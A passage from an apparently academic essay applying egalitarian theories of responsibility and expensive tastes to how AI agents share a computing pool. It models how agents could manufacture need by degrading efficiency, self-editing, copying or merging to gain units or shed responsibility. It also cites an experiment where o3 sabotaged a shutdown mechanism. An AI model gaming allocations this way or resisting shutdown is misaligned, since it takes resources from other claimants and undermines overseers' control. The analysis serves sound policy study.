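The philosopher Richard Arneson also lets people bear the results of their choices, but he would equalise opportunity for welfare. Cohen objects that egalitarians would give a paralysed man a wheelchair even if his sunny temperament gave him more opportunity for happiness than most people. He therefore proposes "equal access to advantage", which counts resources as well as welfare. The difference would matter for an agent whose training has made it content with anything. If the welfare at stake were its own, Arneson's principle would not compensate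 it for a lost routine, but Cohen's could.

Jude learned to love bullfights from reading Hemingway, and Arneson, Dworkin and Cohen would each give him a different amount of money. Suppose most people need 100 dollars a week to reach an ordinary level of welfare, and Jude used to need 40 but now needs 70. According to Cohen, Arneson's principle would keep Jude at 40, because he could have kept his old tastes. Dworkin would give him 100, like everyone else. Cohen would accept 70, which leaves Jude with less money than other people but the same welfare. Clayton explains that Dworkin used Jude to question whether choice should decide who has a claim. Jude chose a more expensive taste, just as Louis did, yet it seems wrong to keep him poor.

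An unusually efficient agent could exploit this sympathy. Suppose agent 9 has an efficiency of 2 and each of the others has 1. The equal-outcome rule gives agent 9 about 53 units. If it lowers its efficiency to 1.5, it gets about 69 units, and its outcome falls by only about 2. It still takes less than an equal share, as Jude does, but it changed itself to get more units, which was not Jude's motive.

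### Comparing agents with the same training

Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, tries to avoid asking of each individual whether they could have acted otherwise. His method has four steps:

1. Society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' social and economic status.
2. Everyone with the same circumstances belongs to the same type.
3. The planner measures how hard people have tried by their rank within their type, not by their absolute effort.
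4. The planner chooses the policy that brings people of equal rank in different types as close as possible to the same outcome, while favouring the worse-off type at each rank.

The third step is there because circumstances also influence effort. In Roemer's illustration, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the range in the advantaged type.

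Suppose 200 agents share 20,000 units. Half had ordinary training, and their efficiencies range evenly from 0.5 to 1. The other half had training that rewarded neediness, and their efficiencies range evenly from 0.25 to 0.5. At every rank, an agent of the second type is half as efficient as an agent of the first, so it needs twice as many units to do equally well. Equalizing outcomes at each rank therefore gives each agent of the second type about 133 units and each agent of the first about 67.

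Agents 2 and 8 both have an efficiency of 0.5, but this puts agent 8 at the top of its type and agent 2 at the bottom of its own. Agent 8 reaches an outcome of about 67, the same as a fully efficient agent with ordinary training, while agent 2 reaches only about 33.

An individual agent gains almost nothing by degrading itself under this policy, since its share depends on its whole type. A developer has more influence because it can train all its agents to be inefficient. Roemer's method would then treat the inefficiency as a circumstance and give each agent more units. Real inefficiency would still lower the agents' outcomes, but agents that faked it could use the extra units at full efficiency.

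The result also depends on which circumstances society lists. If training is not listed, agents 2 and 8 may belong to the same type and have the same rank. Roemer calls leaving circumstances out politically conservative, because his method then attributes their effects to effort.

### Whether choice is what matters

Thomas Scanlon denies that choice explains why expensive tastes have no claim to compensation. Cohen reconstructs his argument, from a 1975 article, roughly as follows:

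1. People sometimes choose to develop a certain interest.
2. It is therefore the sort of interest that a person could develop by choice.
3. Such an interest might never have arisen, so it is objectively peripheral, however much it matters to those who have it.
4. It therefore has no urgent claim, whether or not a particular person chose it.

On this view, it doesn't matter whether Louis trained himself to love claret or picked up the taste by accident. This would help an allocator with poor records, who could reject a demand for full-resolution pictures without finding out where it came from.

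But an agent that can edit itself could choose almost any need, including needs caused by losing its memory or its ability to communicate. If every need that an agent could have chosen is peripheral, hardly any of its needs will count. Scanlon could appeal instead to his list of important interests, but then an agent that had deliberately destroyed its ability to communicate would have as urgent a claim as one that had lost it through a fault.

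Cohen replies by comparing two people who each have an expensive interest they cannot get rid of. One decided to develop it, knowing exactly what it would cost. The other acquired it unknowingly, or developed it before it unforeseeably became expensive. Cohen thinks the second person has a stronger claim of justice, though charity might lead us to help the first.

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reports that Cohen later came to accept claims for expensive tastes that rest on a judgment of value, even if people chose them. A music lover may have cultivated a taste for opera because she thinks it worth loving, and it is her bad luck that opera is expensive. Cohen still refused compensation for chosen tastes that involve no such judgment, and gave his own liking for Diet Coke as an example. Knight objects that nearly every chosen taste rests on some judgment,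 if only that it is worth trying new things. He concludes that Cohen's revised position is either arbitrary or almost the same as equality of welfare.

According to Knight, Cohen did not extend the new allowance to people who welcome the expense itself, an exception that is particularly relevant to manufactured need. Cohen had drawn a similar line in 1989. A believer might ask for help building a monument to his god, but would lose that claim if his religion required the monument because it was expensive. An agent that manufactures need comes close to this, because it looks for an expense that the rule will cover. The exception would exclude agent 2 but not an agent that values privacy and regrets that privacy takes so much computing power.

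### Whether anyone chooses to manufacture need

Neither agent chose its training. Agent 8's training disposed it to delete its routine, and agent 2's gave it its goals, its ability to plan and its interest in spare computing power. If not choosing its training excuses agent 8, it seems that it should excuse agent 2 too.

Knight reports that Dworkin raised a similar objection to Cohen, arguing that all tastes are ultimately unchosen because even cultivated tastes result from deeper ones that people did not cultivate. Even if Louis chose to love claret, he did not choose to be someone who would want to. If no taste is chosen, a cut-off based on choice would have to compensate everyone with low welfare, and an allocator using it would have to compensate for every manufactured need.

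Cohen concedes that his view may leave political philosophy "up to our necks in the free will problem", but he does not think this is a reason to abandon the view. Scanlon offers a way to distinguish the two agents without settling whether anyone could have acted otherwise. According to Roemer and Trannoy, he believes that all behaviour has physical causes, but people can be responsible for what they do if they have thought about it and weighed the alternatives. Agent 2 compared the payment with what it would lose, but Agent 8 made no such comparison.

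However, that distinction rewards thoughtlessness, because a developer whose agents degrade themselves by reflex would receive compensation, while one whose agents reason about it first would not. The allocator could instead check whether the behaviour responds to compensation. If agent 8 keeps its routine whenever it learns that the rule has stopped compensating it, refusing compensation would work as a deterrent, though agent 8 might not deserve the refusal.

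Roemer and Trannoy recommend treating the question as political. Each society has its own idea of what people are responsible for, and economists can work out which policies follow from it. The operators of a shared pool could likewise announce that every agent is responsible for the changes it makes to itself, however it was trained. Agents would then know what they are held responsible for, but announcing the line would not make it fair.

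### Full compensation and neutrality

Agreeing on what agents are responsible for does not settle how much to pay. Fleurbaey and Maniquet distinguish two principles that an allocator may want to follow:

- Compensation: agents that differ only in things for which they are not responsible should reach the same outcome.
- Neutrality: agents that differ only in things for which they are responsible should receive the same resources.

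They show that no allocation can always satisfy both. Their example translates into computing power as follows. Four agents share 400 units. Two of them inherited from their developers a store of finished picture descriptions, which adds 60 to their outcome, and the other two have no store. In each pair, one agent has an efficiency of 1 and the other has chosen an efficiency of 0.5. Each agent's outcome is

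efficiency × units + 60 (if it has a store)

Compensation requires the efficient agent without a store to get 60 more units than the efficient agent with one. For the inefficient agents, the gap has to be 120 units, because each unit does only half as much for them. Neutrality requires the two agents without a store to get the same number of units as each other, and the two agents with a store to do so as well. That would make the gap the same for the efficient and inefficient agents, so no allocation can satisfy both principles.

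The table shows one division that compensates fully and one that is neutral. The neutral division compensates for the missing store as if every agent were fully efficient.

| Agent | Units, full compensation | Outcome | Units, neutral division | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, no store | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Efficient, with store | 70 | 130 | 70 | 130 |
| Inefficient, no store | 160 | 80 | 130 | 65 |
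| Inefficient, with store | 40 | 80 | 70 | 95 |

Dworkin's envy test does not help either, because no division of units passes it if agents compare stores as well as units. The inefficient agent has no store and envies the efficient agent, which has a store, unless it gets at least 120 more units than the efficient agent. But the efficient agent starts to envy the inefficient one once that difference exceeds 60.

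Fleurbaey and Maniquet question whether people who are responsible for their own inefficiency should be compensated for it indirectly, through compensation for another disadvantage. Full compensation has this effect here, because it gives the inefficient agent without a store 30 more units than the efficient one, although the allocator has decided not to compensate for inefficiency. An agent with a small genuine handicap could therefore use it to be compensated for a manufactured one. The neutral division removes this opportunity, but it leaves the inefficient agent without a store 30 units below its counterpart because it lacks a store it never had the chance to own.

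The conflict arises because an agent's efficiency affects how many units of computing power make up for a missing store. If a store were instead always equivalent to 60 units, a gap of 60 units would suit both pairs, and the allocator could satisfy both principles.

### Those whom a strict line abandons

Elizabeth Anderson gave the name "luck egalitarianism" to views that compensate people for bad luck but not for their own choices. In 1999, she objected that such views abandon people in desperate need if the need is their own fault. Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of a reckless motorcyclist who crashes and will die without expensive treatment. Under a strict cut-off between luck and choice, he would seem to get no help, which few egalitarians would accept.

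The same could happen to an agent and, more importantly, to the people it serves. Suppose agent 2 irreversibly lowers its efficiency to 0.01. If the allocator refuses to compensate it, the agent has 100 units and an outcome of 1. A patient who relies on it to read medicine labels would then suffer for a decision they had no part in. If the loss could be reversed, the allocator might spare the patient by providing the few resources needed for a repair. But on Cohen's principle, justice would not require even that, because agent 2 could have avoided the loss.

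Cohen allows other values to limit the pursuit of equality, so an egalitarian could hold that the motorcyclist has no claim of justice and still want to treat him. But his treatment would then depend on other people's goodwill. A firmer reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum, whatever the cause of their need.

Such a guarantee still lets agents manufacture need up to the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the allocator uses the cost-covering rule and covers the first 20 units of any need whatever its cause, and anything above that only if the agent is not responsible for it. If none of the ten agents has a genuine need, agent 2 can falsely claim 20 units and end up with 118, a gain of 18. If agent 1 genuinely needs 50 units and the other nine each falsely claim 20, agent 1 has 77 units left for its work instead of 95, while each of the others has 97.

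A guaranteed minimum outcome leaves even more room for manipulation. Bringing an agent with an efficiency of 0.1 up to an outcome of 60 takes 600 units, so an agent that convincingly pretended to be that inefficient would receive more than half the pool.

Another reply is to help first and ask for repayment later. The motorcyclist gets his operation and then a bill. Agent 2 might receive 82 extra units this month and give back about 8 a month for the next ten months. An agent that had faked its need would gain only temporary use of the units, provided it did not shut down before returning them. But if agent 2's loss is real and permanent, the repayments reduce its monthly outcome from 50 to about 46 once the aid has ended. Repayment then delays the hardship and spreads it over ten months, and the agent's user still bears part of it.

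### Fairness and incentives

A responsibility cut-off can serve fairness, by making agents bear the results of their own choices, or it can remove the incentive to manufacture need. These aims lead to the same decision for agents 1 and 2, but they lead to different decisions in other cases.

Suppose agent 10 deleted its picture-shrinking routine a year before anyone had thought of a compensation rule, knowing this would make it slower. By Cohen's 1989 test, it has no claim, because it could have avoided the loss. But refusing compensation would not deter anyone from manufacturing need, since agent 10 could not have deleted the routine to get compensation that did not yet exist. If agent 8, by contrast, really could not have avoided the deletion, fairness favours compensating it, but that would give developers a reason to train more agents like it.

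| Agent | Why it needs more | Fairness, by Cohen's 1989 test | Removing the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | It works for a blind user | Compensate | No reason to refuse |
| Agent 2 | It wanted the compensation | Refuse | Refuse |
| Agent 8 | Its training disposed it to degrade itself | Compensate, at least in part | Refuse |
| Agent 10 | It deleted a routine before the rule existed | Refuse | No reason to refuse |

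The conflict over agent 8 could become serious. If five of the ten agents had the same training and each halved its efficiency, the equal-outcome rule would give each of them about 133 units and each of the others about 67. Everyone's outcome would fall from 100 to about 67. If the allocator refused to compensate the five, their outcomes would fall to 50, while the others' would stay at 100.

The allocator may be able to avoid this choice by making the developer supply the extra units. Clayton reports Dworkin's distinction between causal responsibility (who or what brought a disadvantage about) and consequential responsibility (who should bear the loss). Agent 8 deleted the routine, but that does not mean agent 8 or its user has to bear the loss. If its developer had to supply another 100 units, agent 8 would have 200 and reach an outcome of 100, and the other nine agents would keep what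 they had. The developer would also have a reason to change the training, even if it had not meant to produce needy agents. If the developer has gone out of business or nobody can identify it, the allocator still has to choose between treating agent 8 fairly and discouraging the next developer.

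## Who answers for a need after the agent has changed or been copied

A responsibility cut-off assumes that the agent asking for compensation is the one that made the choice. Suppose none of the ten agents has a special need until agent 2 moves its users' pictures into an encrypted store that takes 50 units to run. It values the added privacy at 20 units. Full compensation under the cost-covering rule would leave it with the equivalent of 115 units, 95 for its work and 20 in privacy. An allocator who held it responsible would give it only 100, leaving it with the equivalent of 70.

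Agent 2 therefore erases its memories, replaces most of its code and changes how it reasons. It keeps only its interest in describing pictures and its concern for privacy. If the result is a different individual, that individual has a real need it did not choose, and the agent that chose it is gone. Under the test of choice and luck, the new agent has had bad brute luck, so the allocator compensates it for the need that the cut-off was meant to exclude.

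Agent 2 would do this only if it didn't mind being replaced. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls a goal "indexical" if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Agent 2 has no reason to make way for a successor if it wants to describe the pictures itself, but a successor with more units will do if it only wants someone to describe them.

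### What makes it the same agent

We can usually identify a person by their body, but hardware is little help in identifying an AI agent, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres. Arbel and colleagues therefore look to psychological accounts of identity, which they trace to John Locke. On these accounts, beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they work together to produce its actions. An AI agent, in their sense, is whatever behaves as though it is pursuing a coherent set of goals, whether or not it is conscious. Agent 2's trick fails by this standard, because its successor is still pursuing the same two goals.

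Arbel and colleagues admit that psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive. They compare an agent whose weights, instructions and memories are gradually replaced to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced every plank as it sailed. An agent's goals are also hard to identify from outside, since two agents can behave alike while pursuing different ones.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes a much narrower criterion. Two AI systems of the same kind are identical at a given time only if they perform the same function, follow the same operating specifications and are equally trustworthy. A faulty copy of a tool for finding bone fractures is therefore not identical to a copy that works well. This criterion may suit a hospital deciding whether to rely on a particular copy, but it would work badly for an allocator.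 If the same standard applied over time, an agent could become a different system just by making itself less reliable, so whenever an agent really degraded itself, the resulting system might not be responsible for the damage.

Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees, so an allocator who found the argument persuasive might ask how strongly the successor is connected to agent 2 instead of whether it is agent 2.

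The allocator could also assign responsibility without deciding whether the successor is the same agent. People often have to pay for what someone else did, as when an employer covers the cost of an employee's mistake. A company can remain liable after all its staff have changed. Agent 2's successor might likewise inherit the refusal of compensation along with the encrypted store.

### Five ways to change

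These approaches differ on who should bear the cost of the store. The table applies each one to five changes agent 2 might make after adopting the store. The answers are inferences from the general principles.

| Change | If a chain of continuity is enough | If responsibility depends on the strength of connection | If liability passes to successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Agent 2 | Agent 2, almost in full | Agent 2 |
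| Gradual series of edits | The latest version | Mostly the other claimants, after enough edits | The latest version |
| Deletion of memory | Agent 2, if its goals and skills remain | Agent 2 in part, depending on how much memory counts | Agent 2 |
| Copy | Unclear, because both copies continue agent 2 equally well | Each copy, almost in full | Each copy, for its own store |
| Merger with agent 3 | Unclear, because the result continues both agents | The merged agent, for perhaps half | The merged agent, for the store but not for agent 3's needs |

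The gradual case shows the difference between continuity and connection. Suppose each edit preserves 90% of the remaining connection to the original agent. Each version closely resembles the one before it, so continuity is preserved, but after 11 edits only about 31% of the connection to the agent that adopted the store remains.

If agent 2 is replaced by two copies that then diverge, they cannot both be the same individual as agent 2, since they are not the same individual as each other. But if neither is, agent 2 could escape responsibility by copying itself. Copying affects needs and debts differently. If each copy runs its own encrypted store, the need has doubled, and each copy can cover its own. If agent 2 owed the pool 45 units when it made the copies, they still owe only 45 between them.

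The allocator can handle the merger more easily if it records where each need came from, not just which agent has it. Suppose agent 3 had a genuine need of 30 units. The allocator can cover those 30 and refuse the 50 for the store without deciding whether the merged agent is agent 2, agent 3 or neither.

### Changing more to owe less

Reducing an agent's responsibility as it becomes less connected to its earlier self rewards it for changing itself more thoroughly. The reduction may still seem fair, since we might think differently of someone who made a reckless choice at 20 once they are 70 and have entirely different values.

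Let s be the strength of the connection, from 0 for a complete stranger to 1 for an unchanged agent. The allocator covers the share of the store's cost for which the agent is not responsible, which is 1 − s. After the store has used its 50 units, the agent's position, including the 20 units' worth of privacy, is

value to the agent = 115 − 45s

An unchanged agent ends up with 70, so it would do better without the store. One that keeps half its connection ends up with 92.5, and one that keeps a tenth ends up with 110.5. Agent 2 gains from the whole manoeuvre if it reduces the connection to less than a third and the changes don't make it much worse at its work. The 11 small edits would be enough.

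Merging is a less attractive way of weakening the connection. If agents 2 and 3 become one agent with half the responsibility, the allocator covers 25 units of the store's cost. The pool now has nine claimants, so the merged agent receives about 133 units. The two would have received 200 in total if they had stayed separate.

An allocator could reduce the problem by judging the connection between an agent and its successor only by their goals. Agent 2 could then escape responsibility only by creating a successor that no longer wanted what agent 2 wants, which would defeat the purpose. But memories and code are much easier to compare than goals, so an allocator might rely on them even though they are what an agent can most readily give up.

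### Fresh starts

An allocator might also release an agent from the consequences of its past choices without claiming that it has become someone else. Fleurbaey defends this for people who change their preferences and regret what they did before. His chapter *Fresh starts* distinguishes between regret that comes from learning something and regret that comes from a genuine change in preferences.

Calo-Blanco (2016), in *Health, responsibility and taxation with a fresh start*, summarises the dispute over fresh starts. Arneson and Dworkin object that some people would fake regret to get extra resources, and that it is unfair to give people who regret their spending the benefits of frugality they never practised. Fleurbaey replies that hardly anyone would object to fresh starts if they were free, so the real complaint is that other people have to pay, which is true of any redistribution. He adds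 that a well-designed policy can limit what people gain by pretending, and that people have more freedom if they don't have to bear the consequences of their early choices for ever.

*Beyond Individual Responsibility for Lifestyle* (Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert, 2014) applies the idea to health. *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices* (Albertsen, 2015) sets out an example in which everyone has 150 units to spend in each of two periods. Half of the people spend their units on healthy activities in both periods. The others spend their first 150 units on junk food and parties, and half of them later regret it. Those who regret it regard those units as wasted, so by their new standards they have had only 150 units while everyone else has had 300.

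The proposed remedy taxes everyone 30 units in the first period. The tax funds a 120-unit voucher for those who lived unhealthily, and they can spend it only on healthy activities. Everyone then has 270 units' worth of what they now value. People who still prefer parties have no use for the voucher, so they have no reason to feign regret.

Suppose the ten agents live under the same policy, with describing pictures in place of healthy activities. Agent 2 first indexes an archive, which counts as the unhealthy choice. If it cares only about the archive, it gains nothing by changing its preferences to use the voucher, because it would then do 120 units' worth of indexing instead of 270. The policy therefore still works against agents that could exploit it only by giving up what they want.

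It fails if agent 2 cared about both tasks from the beginning. Agent 2 spends 120 units on the archive and then 270 on pictures, so by its own standards all 390 units have gone to useful work. Requiring proof that agent 2's preferences have really changed would not help, because once the index is finished, it can delete its interest in the archive at almost no loss. Its regret would then be genuine, so it would pass any test of sincerity.

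Albertsen's objections to fresh starts for people also become more serious for self-modifying agents. Under a fresh-start policy, someone who spends 200 units on a life they later regret has a stronger claim than someone who spends 150. In a version with three periods, people who change their minds twice receive an extra 80 units each time and use 420 in all, while everyone else uses 260. Hardly anyone would change their outlook on life twice to get the extra units, but a self-modifying agent could do so every month.

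Fleurbaey's argument about freedom is still partly persuasive. An agent that learns its old project was harmful should perhaps have a chance to start again. Its regret comes from new information, whereas agent 2's comes from an edit it made after getting what it wanted. An allocator with good records could sometimes tell these cases apart. In Calo-Blanco's model, the best policy helps people who regret their choices, but it also taxes non-medical consumption so that they have less to regret. As a similar safeguard, an allocator could restrict changes that an agent would find hard to undo.

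### Copies that each claim a share

Copying raises another problem, because each copy may claim its own share. Even an equal split, which gives agents no reason to lower their efficiency, is vulnerable to this. If agent 2 makes one copy, the pool has 11 claimants, and agent 2 and its copy together receive about 182 units. A single agent that halved its efficiency would get the same amount under the equal-outcome rule, but agent 2 and its copy can use all of it at full efficiency. If agent 2 makes 90 copies, it and its copies receive 910 units in total, and the other nine agents get 10 each.

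Shulman and Bostrom describe the same danger for a universal basic income. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, a rapidly copying population could soon exhaust the budget, and an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If a government instead spent the money wherever it did the most good, most of it would go to digital minds with low living costs, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep one of them alive for a year.

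*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that fair treatment doesn't require equal payments. It points out that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, a government could pay humans more.

Suppose a fund pays out 1,000,000 units a month to 1,000 people, each of whom needs 500 units to live. A digital mind that needs 5 units joins them, and the number of such minds doubles every day. If every claimant is entitled to an equal share, each payment falls below 500 units on the tenth day. If the fund instead pays each claimant what it needs, the money runs out on the seventeenth day, so compensating for need delays the problem by only a week.

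The amount at stake also depends on how one counts the copies. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or merely another instance of the original. If all the copies were one person, they might be entitled to only one payment between them, but this would be harsh once they had diverged and had different projects and users.

Shulman and Bostrom's practical suggestions avoid the question. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably respond by limiting the number of children or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that restrictions we would accept for human beings then may also be acceptable for digital minds. In the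 ten-agent pool, an equivalent rule would make agent 2 divide its 100 units among its copies, so that copying could not increase its total.

How an agent regards its copies affects whether it would respond to such limits. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. But the same prompt also told the models that they would never run again, so they may have resisted more because the shutdown seemed more important.

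### Making someone pay without settling identity

Arbel and colleagues propose to sidestep the philosophy with a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which human beings would own and AI systems would run. It would work like this:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp, and a public register records who owns it.
2. The A-corp can hold money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued.
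3. A managing AI holds a secure digital key. It can issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to make purchases of up to $100.
4. The law treats everything done with the key or these permissions as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp cannot excuse itself by saying that one of its AIs went too far.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets.

The reasoning is that AI agents need resources to achieve anything, so whoever controls the A-corp will share the key only with AIs it trusts, since any AI that holds the key could lose everything the A-corp owns. A copy does not automatically receive its own assets, so whatever it uses leaves less for the original.

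The proposal mainly concerns harms such as fraud and hacking, but it could be adapted to compensation. The allocator would credit computing power to registered accounts and record which needs the users of each account had created for themselves. If agent 2's successor drew on agent 2's account, it would get 100 units and no compensation for the store, however much it had changed. Copies would share the account, and a merged agent would take on the restrictions of both accounts.

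An agent might respond by abandoning its account and opening a new one. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding an A-corp to discourage this, but it seems less likely to do so in a shared pool, where an eleventh account would bring in about 91 units every month. The allocator could therefore let liability follow lineage as well as assets. If the version history shows that a new claimant descends from agent 2, the claimant inherits the restriction even if it has never used agent 2's account. But thousands of agents may descend from the same model, and it would make no sense to hold all of them responsible for what one did. Liability should pass only to agents that descend from agent 2 after it adopted the store, and only for the needs they inherited from it.

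Making the successor bear the cost can deter agent 2 even if the two are different individuals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law can deter them only by treating them as one agent and punishing both. Agent 2 is more like these cooperative twins, because it expects its successor to carry on its work. If agent 2 didn't care what its successor could do with the extra units, it would have had no reason to create the successor. Refusing to compensate the successor therefore removes the benefit agent 2 hoped for.

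The allocator could also turn to the agent's owner or developer. The law has little alternative at present because, as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, it imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. An owner also stays the same when an agent rewrites, copies or merges itself, so it remains clear who should pay. But owners may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to supervise everything their agents do. The legal scholar Waltermann considers it a misconception that holding the AI system itself liable would let its owner escape liability. Under the A-corp proposal, the owner could lose the whole investment, and courts could pursue the owner personally in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

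With a bond, no one has to find the responsible party afterwards. Before adopting the store or creating a successor that depends on it, agent 2 would have to set aside enough units to run the store. If the store uses 50 units a month for a year, the bond is 600 units. Agent 2 would then adopt the store only if it valued the privacy at more than 50 units a month, since the other nine agents would no longer contribute.

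The drawback is that 600 units is six months of an agent's share. Agents with savings or rich owners could still change themselves, while others could not afford even a worthwhile improvement. The allocator also has to estimate the need in advance, and an agent could understate it. If the bond ran out after a few months, the successor would still have the need, and the allocator would again have to decide whether to pay.

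### The successor that chose nothing

All of these arrangements except the bond and the owner's liability leave an innocent successor without compensation. If agent 2's successor is a different individual, it seems unfair to make it suffer for a decision it never made, just as it would be unfair to refuse to feed a child because the parents had failed to post a bond.

Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle that strengthens this objection. It holds that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. On this principle, a successor that agent 2 created to collect compensation matters as much as one that became needy through a fault. The allocator could still compensate them differently, but it would need a reason other than a difference in moral status.

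Deterrence is such a reason, though an uncomfortable one, because it makes the successor go without in order to influence its predecessor. It also works only if the predecessor believes that the allocator will refuse. An allocator known to be sympathetic would encourage more agents to create needy successors.

However, the successor may be less helpless than a child, because if it can edit itself, it can often remove the need it inherited. Agent 2's successor could close the encrypted store and use all 100 of its units for its work. On Cohen's principle, it could ask for help with closing the store but not for compensation to keep it. It might object that it sincerely values privacy, but so do other agents that lack the resources for an encrypted store.

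This answer does not help a successor whose need is irreversible, such as one that can no longer work without the store. The allocator could compensate the successor and recover the units from agent 2's owner, or from a bond if there is one. If there is neither an owner nor a bond, the allocator must either let an innocent agent and its users go without or compensate a manufactured need. Requiring bonds only for irreversible changes would make such cases rarer without preventing agents from trying changes they can undo.

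## Whether compensation must be capped

An allocator that cannot find out who caused a need, or that does not want to abandon an innocent successor, can still cap compensation. The cap applies even to real needs, so the allocator does not have to investigate the agent's past.

### The argument for a cap

No source makes the case for capping what self-modifying agents can receive, but the results so far suggest this argument:

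1. An agent can manufacture need without practical limit.
2. The allocator cannot reliably establish where a need came from.
3. Agents gain by manufacturing need.
4. The pool is finite.
5. Without a cap, manufactured need will therefore take most of what the other claimants would have had.

How much an agent can gain by faking need depends on the kind of need. An agent that falsely claims a 1,000-unit need under the cost-covering rule would get the whole pool of 1,000 units. Under the equal-outcome rule, an agent that pretends to be less and less efficient gets ever closer to the whole pool. But an allocator that knows speech models use at most 50 units would not believe a claim for 1,000. It has no such benchmark for general inefficiency, because there is hardly any limit to how wasteful a program can be.

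The claim about the origins of needs holds only where records are poor, because a complete version history would often show who deleted a routine and when. The claim that agents gain from manufacturing need also has exceptions, such as when an agent suffers a lasting loss of efficiency under the equal-outcome rule.

A finite pool causes different problems under the two rules. The cost-covering rule can run out of units. If each of the ten agents needs 100 units before it can start work, nothing is left for the work itself. The equal-outcome rule never runs out, because it only divides what there is, but it can greatly reduce everyone's outcome. If one agent's efficiency really falls to 0.01, everyone's outcome drops from 100 to about 9. If a second agent's efficiency falls as far, everyone's outcome drops to about 5, and if all ten agents' efficiencies do, it drops to 1.

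Under the equal-outcome rule, the argument therefore also needs the premise that it is wrong to let everyone become so much worse off for the sake of the least efficient. Philosophers were debating this long before anyone worried about self-modifying agents, because illness and disability can create genuine needs as large as manufactured ones.

### Genuine needs that could absorb everything

In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the philosopher Andrew Williams describes a "problem of cost". If the worst-off person has absolute priority, society must help them however little they benefit and however much everyone else loses. Williams finds this implausible. A more moderate view gives the worst off some extra weight, but then someone has to judge how much.

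Rawls's difference principle gives the worst off absolute priority, but it counts only primary goods such as income. Rawls also assumed that a just society would rarely have to impose large sacrifices for tiny benefits. In his final reply to Sen, he added that society should restore people who fall ill to the level of normal, cooperating citizens if it can do so without jeopardising other essential spending. He thought it obvious that we have a duty to people with grave and permanent disabilities, but he was unsure how weighty that duty is or whether his theory could cover it.

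Michael Otsuka argues that equality of resources, taken strictly, would demand what he calls "mutually shared misery" if it requires that nobody envy anyone else's combination of wealth and abilities. This is because some people are so severely incapacitated that compensating them is impossible or fantastically expensive. Otsuka is sympathetic to the view that equality is one value among several, in which case other values could justify stopping before that point. The equal-outcome rule has the same implication, and an allocator could defend a cap on compensation in the same way.

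Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested how far people would go in compensating for need. They asked separate groups of young men and women to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a certain vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind in one version of the question, 20 in another and 9.1 in a third.

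| Division | Smith gets 50 mg per fruit (163 people) | 20 mg (146 people) | 9.1 mg (52 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of the vitamin | 82% | 82% | 38% |
| Half of each kind of fruit to each person | 8% | 4% | 17% |
| Half the grapefruit to each, all the avocados to Smith | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| Most of the grapefruit to Jones, everything else to Smith | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| All the grapefruit to Jones, all the avocados to Smith | 2% | 3% | 12% |

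The equal-outcome rule would require Smith and Jones to get equal amounts of the vitamin. As Smith's metabolism worsens, Jones's share falls from eight grapefruit to four and then to two, although nothing about Jones has changed. Yaari and Bar-Hillel object that the rule would go on "mercilessly cutting" his share if Smith's metabolism got any worse. In the 9.1-milligram version, the rule leaves each of them with about 200 milligrams, but 62% of respondents preferred a division that was better for Jones. The most popular of these divisions gives Smith all the avocados, which are useless to Jones, and splits the grapefruit equally, so Jones gets 600 milligrams and Smith about 164.

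Many people therefore seem to accept a cap once a claimant becomes inefficient enough, though 52 answers are too few to say where it should start. Support for equalising also depends on whether the inefficiency reflects needs or tastes. When the same numbers described tastes, as how much Jones and Smith would pay for the fruit, only 28% supported the equalising division in the 50-milligram version and 6% in the 20-milligram version.

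Yaari and Bar-Hillel studied only claimants who regard telling the truth as a moral obligation, and they told respondents that doctors had examined both Jones and Smith. They did not ask what Jones would owe Smith if Smith could change his own metabolism.

### Covering part of the cost

The simplest cap pays only part of the cost of each need. Suppose each of the ten agents can again adopt a 50-unit requirement that gives it a private benefit worth 20 units. If the cost-covering rule pays only a fraction a of the cost, an agent that is alone in adopting the requirement ends up with

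50 + 45a units for its work + 20 in private benefit = 70 + 45a

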